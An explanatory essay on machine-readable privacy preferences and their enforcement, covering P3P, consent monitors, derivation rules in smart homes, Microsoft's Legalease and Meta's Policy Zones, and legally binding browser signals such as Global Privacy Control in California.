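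An example is Parket, a car park company whose cameras read number plates. Parket needs the plates for billing but would also like to use them for commercial offers. Alice, a regular customer, wants the offers, but only in Lyon, and she doesn't want Parket to pass her data on.

| | Parket's policy | Alice's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | number plate | number plate |
| Collector | Parket | Parket |
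| Condition | none | the car is in Lyon |
| Purpose | commercial offers | commercial offers |
| Delete by | 21 March 2019 | 21 March 2019 |
| Other recipients | ParketWW, a sister company, until 26 April 2019 | none |

Alice's device agrees only if Parket's policy is at least as strict as hers on every line. Parket's policy fails on the condition and the recipients, so the device refuses, and Parket can reply with a stricter policy. One purpose can include another. If Alice allows advertising, she also allows a newsletter, but permission for a newsletter doesn't extend to other advertising.

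The comparison covers only what Parket promises, so Pardo and Le Métayer also let Alice explore what could happen if a company broke its promise. A program called a model checker tries every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of the companies involved. When the model assumes that ParketWW might illegally pass data to an insurer, the program finds that the insurer could profile Alice if she allows the transfer to ParketWW, but not if she forbids it. The program considers only the violations that someone has entered as possible, so it would not warn her that Parket itself might sell her number plate to the insurer unless that was one of them.

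### Why few people used the early languages

The idea of checking data use against a person's preferences goes back to the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) of the late 1990s. Websites were to describe their practices in a standard format, and the browser would compare them with the user's wishes. According to the review in *DataProVe* (Ta, 2020), P3P's companion language, APPEL, let users specify only what they found unacceptable. Pardo and Le Métayer add that P3P could not describe transfers to other companies and did not define precisely how software should carry out a policy, so two programs could treat the same policy differently.

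A bigger obstacle was that websites had little reason to describe their practices truthfully. Internet Explorer used short P3P statements to decide which cookies to accept, but it could not check whether the statements were true, and other major browsers mostly ignored them. For a time Google sent the text "This is not a P3P policy" in place of a statement, and Internet Explorer accepted its cookies because it skipped terms it did not recognise.

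In 2002 researchers at IBM proposed moving the check inside the company, using what they called Hippocratic databases. Such a database stores the permitted purposes alongside the data. Every query has to include a purpose, and the database returns only the records of people who have allowed that purpose. Adapting its databases and programs is a lot of work for a company, and an employee can still enter the wrong purpose.

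A database also loses control of data once somebody copies it elsewhere. Later languages therefore attached the policy to the data, as a "sticky policy". In the PrimeLife Privacy Policy Language, such a policy can include duties triggered by particular events. A-PPL, an extension for cloud services, covers retention, logging and notification. But a recipient who can read the data can usually copy it without the policy, so sticky policies depend on every recipient's cooperation.

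### Before, during and after

Pardo and Le Métayer distinguish three times at which someone can check a policy: before the system runs, while it runs, and afterwards.

DataProVe checks a system's design before anyone builds the system. The designer describes which components collect, store and exchange which data, and writes a policy with seven parts: collection, use, storage, deletion, transfer, who may possess the data, and who may link it with other data. The tool turns each part into a logical statement and tries to prove it from the system description.

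Suppose a clinic's policy forbids its booking service from linking a patient's disease with her workplace, but the system design sends the service a list of diagnoses and a list of employers, both with patient numbers. A tool of this kind can detect that the service could match the two lists, and the designer can then remove the numbers from one of them. In DataProVe, an organisation that is not allowed to have a type of data is also not allowed to calculate it, so the check covers some inferences. The check does not cover a data feed that an engineer later adds without updating the design.

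Checking while the system runs can stop a disallowed use. *Consent verification monitoring* (Robol, Breaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a program has to request access to a person's data, and a monitor looks up that person's consent history before granting it. If the lender had such a monitor and its marketing program requested the applicant's score in April, the monitor would find her objection from March and deny access.

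Some programs access the database without going through the monitor. The system logs what they do, and the monitor compares the log with the consent history afterwards. Suppose the applicant objected on 12 March, and the log shows that the lender used her score on 20 March for "loan review" and on 4 April for "marketing". The monitor flags the marketing entry. By then the lender has already used the score, but the applicant or an authority has evidence of it.

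This works only if the log is complete and the stated purposes are true. If an employee had entered "loan review" on 4 April, the monitor would have found nothing wrong. The lender could publish a daily commitment to its log, which would stop it from changing entries later but not from recording false ones.

The monitor also needs the right rule for withdrawn consent. Suppose a woman consents in January and withdraws her consent in March, and in April the company opens data it collected in February. Robol and colleagues distinguish two kinds of withdrawal. The first blocks only data collected afterwards, so the monitor would approve this access. The second also blocks older data, so the monitor would refuse it. They believe the GDPR lets a company choose the first kind, but that is doubtful. Under Article 7(3), withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the European Data Protection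 Board's guidelines on consent require the controller to stop the processing once consent is withdrawn. A monitor with the wrong setting would approve unlawful uses and report no violations.

### "But not to infer when I am at home"

Most of these languages control who gets data and for what purpose. Someone may be happy for a company to have her data but object to a particular conclusion it could draw from them. *Decentralizing Privacy Enforcement for Internet of Things Smart Objects* (Sagirlar, Carminati and Ferrari, 2018) describes a way for people to name categories of information that nobody may derive from their data.

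Their example is Charlotte, whose flat has sensors for temperature and electricity use. She shares the temperature with her smart home company to run the heating, but forbids it to derive sensitive information, such as how many people are in a room. Each reading carries her preference, its category and a history of what devices have done with it. The devices also have a list of derivation rules. One of these states that multiplying temperature by electricity use gives an estimate of the number of people, which is sensitive. (The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification.)

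When a device does this multiplication, it labels the result as sensitive and adds the step to the history. Before the result leaves the flat, a gateway checks the history, finds the forbidden category and withholds the result. A result inherits the restrictions on all the data used to compute it, so this limit applies even though Charlotte had not put it on her electricity readings. In the researchers' tests, partly on a simulated network, these checks added less than 10% to processing time.

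Suppose a customer allows her electricity company to use her readings for billing, but not to infer when she is at home. In this model, her preference names the readings, the company, the purpose "billing" and the forbidden category "presence". Her meter takes a reading every hour. One program adds up 300 kilowatt-hours for the month, multiplies them by €0.30 and labels the resulting €90 as a bill, which the gateway lets through. Another program marks every hour with more than 0.4 kilowatt-hours as "someone at home". If the derivation rules include this step, the result gets the label "presence" and the gateway withholds it. If nobody thought to include it, the result gets a harmless label and goes to the company.

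The gateway cannot control what happens after data leaves the home. If the company receives the hourly readings for billing, it can use its own computers to look for the busy hours. The gateway can check only the purpose the company declared. It would be safer for the meter to calculate the bill itself and send only the €90, perhaps with a zero-knowledge proof that the amount is correct.

A bill of €15 for August suggests that she was away, so a rule against releasing anything that helps to predict her presence would block the bill as well. Somebody has to decide how much a permitted result may reveal, and a list of category names does not set that limit.

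### How a learned model gets around the rule

Suppose the electricity company trains a model to predict the best time to phone each customer. For one customer it predicts "after 6 p.m.", which is when she gets home. No derivation rule covers phone calls, so the result does not get the label "presence".

The model may not need her meter readings. It could use the readings of customers who allowed this use to learn that people who open the company's app in the evening are usually at home then, and apply that pattern to her use of the app. Her preference covers only electricity readings, so a perfect log of how the company used her readings would show no violation. This is the problem of proxies again, except that she has expressly forbidden the inference.

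An auditor could test what the model's output reveals, whatever the company calls it, by asking volunteers to record when they are at home and checking how well the output predicts this. Suppose they are at home 60% of the time, so always guessing "at home" is right 60% of the time. If guesses based on the output are right 85% of the time, the company is in effect inferring presence. The test requires access to the model and willing volunteers, and an authority would still have to choose the accuracy, somewhere between 60% and 85%, above which the output counts as inferring presence.

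The purpose of a data use is hard to establish even when no learned model is involved. A computer can record which program read which table and when. But the same query for addresses and payment histories could serve a fraud investigation or a mailing list. The purpose depends on what people do with the results, which may happen in another program or weeks later.

### Purpose limits at Microsoft

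Large companies have tried to enforce limits automatically on the purposes for which data is used. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) describes an early system at Microsoft's search engine Bing. Privacy staff wrote rules in a simple language called Legalease. One such rule might ban the use of IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, for advertising unless they are shortened. A program called Grok traced how data moved between files and programs. If a program copied IP addresses into a new file, Grok gave that file the same label as the original data. The system then looked for labelled data in advertising programs.

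The system covered about 77,000 data-processing jobs a day. Updating the map of data flows took 20 minutes, and checking several weeks of activity against the rules took 10. Twelve privacy specialists with little programming experience learned Legalease from a single page and mostly translated policy clauses correctly.

Labelling the data was harder. Grok inferred what a column contained from its name, and at first it labelled "emailResponseRate", which is a number, as an email address. After twelve teams of developers had checked key labels, the researchers considered the labels reliable for 60% of the map. They had even less evidence of purpose, which they inferred from the job of whoever ran the program. If someone on the abuse-detection team ran it, the system recorded the purpose as detecting abuse, and it would have done so even if that person was compiling a list for advertisers. The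 researchers gave these inferences a low confidence rating.

### Purpose limits at Meta

Meta has built a much larger system called Policy Zones. Meta (2024) explains it with an invented rule that staff may use "banana data" for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. Engineers label the data, and the system checks where each program sends it. At first it only records violations, so that engineers can correct their programs. After they do, it blocks new violations.

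In an account of its data warehouse, Meta (2025) reports that Policy Zones analyses tens of millions of data flows a day and carries out trillions of consent checks an hour. If a program uses labelled information about messages, such as delivery times, to count the messages each user sends, the resulting table must normally carry the same label, and so must a spam filter trained on this information. In a separate account, Meta (2025) describes similar controls for its AI glasses, where training on protected data can start only if all the training data is permitted for that purpose. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) describes maps of Meta's data flows with billions of connections.

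This approach handles learned models better than a list of forbidden categories does, because the label restricts anything a program computes from the data, whether the company calls the result "presence" or "best time to phone". The label does not help if the company reaches the same conclusion from other, unlabelled data.

But labels that spread to everything computed from the labeled data soon cover harmless results too, such as a total for a whole country. Meta therefore lets engineers remove a label under set rules, in some cases after review by a specialist. These decisions deserve the closest scrutiny, because a mistaken one lifts the restrictions on the result and everything later computed from it. Coverage is also incomplete, because programs in general-purpose languages are harder to trace than standard database queries. For some of these programs, Meta still relies on keeping data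 for different purposes apart. Marsala (2025), a Meta engineer, gave a conference talk on early versions of Policy Zones and why some approaches were ineffective.

All of this is Meta's own account. The trillions of checks it reports show that the system is heavily used, but they don't show whether its labels are right, and Meta gives no figures for how many forbidden uses the system has blocked or missed. Meta promises "transparent and verifiable" guarantees for the glasses but mentions no way for users or authorities to inspect the rules, labels or logs. A European authority could demand all three under Article 58 of the GDPR. It could start with the list of removed labels, then choose some users who have objected to a particular use and trace their data through the logs. A user can request her own data, but that would not show her how Meta applied its rules to it.

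### Signals that the law enforces

The preference signals that authorities now enforce are much simpler than these languages. The browser setting Do Not Track asked websites not to track users, but companies could ignore it, as Direct Message News' *Global Privacy Control improved on Do Not Track* (2026) explains. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, also sends a single instruction, but in California it counts as a legally binding objection to the sale or sharing of personal information.

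Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a company that receives the signal from a visitor who is not logged in and whom it cannot identify must apply the objection to his browser and any profile linked to it, even one without a name. If a customer is logged in, the company must also apply the objection to her account and to offline sales of her data. If she later logs in from a device that sends no signal, the company may not treat the missing signal as consent.

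The agency, now called CalPrivacy, has tested websites itself. De La Torre (2026) reports in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* that the vehicle maker Polaris agreed to a settlement of $910,986, partly because it had ignored browser signals. The agency also observed that clicking "Decline All" on the company's website activated a Meta pixel, code that notifies Meta of a visit. The joint investigation led to Minnesota's first enforcement action under its privacy law.

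Anyone can run a test like this without the company's help, because browsers have a built-in tool that lists the connections a page opens. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would make the result easier to interpret. Companies would have to honour the signal before activating any tracking technology used to sell or share data, so starting such a tracker first would be a violation. The proposal, which is open for public comment until 20 January 2027, would also name Global Privacy Control.

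European law has begun to provide for something similar. Article 21(5) of the GDPR lets people object by automated means when they use online services, and the proposed Digital Omnibus would require websites to respect machine-readable choices about consent.

A browser test shows only what leaves the user's device, so it cannot detect data that the company's server later passes to an advertiser. The Californian signal also covers only sale and sharing, so a retailer that honours it can still infer from a user's purchases that she is pregnant and choose its own advertisements accordingly.
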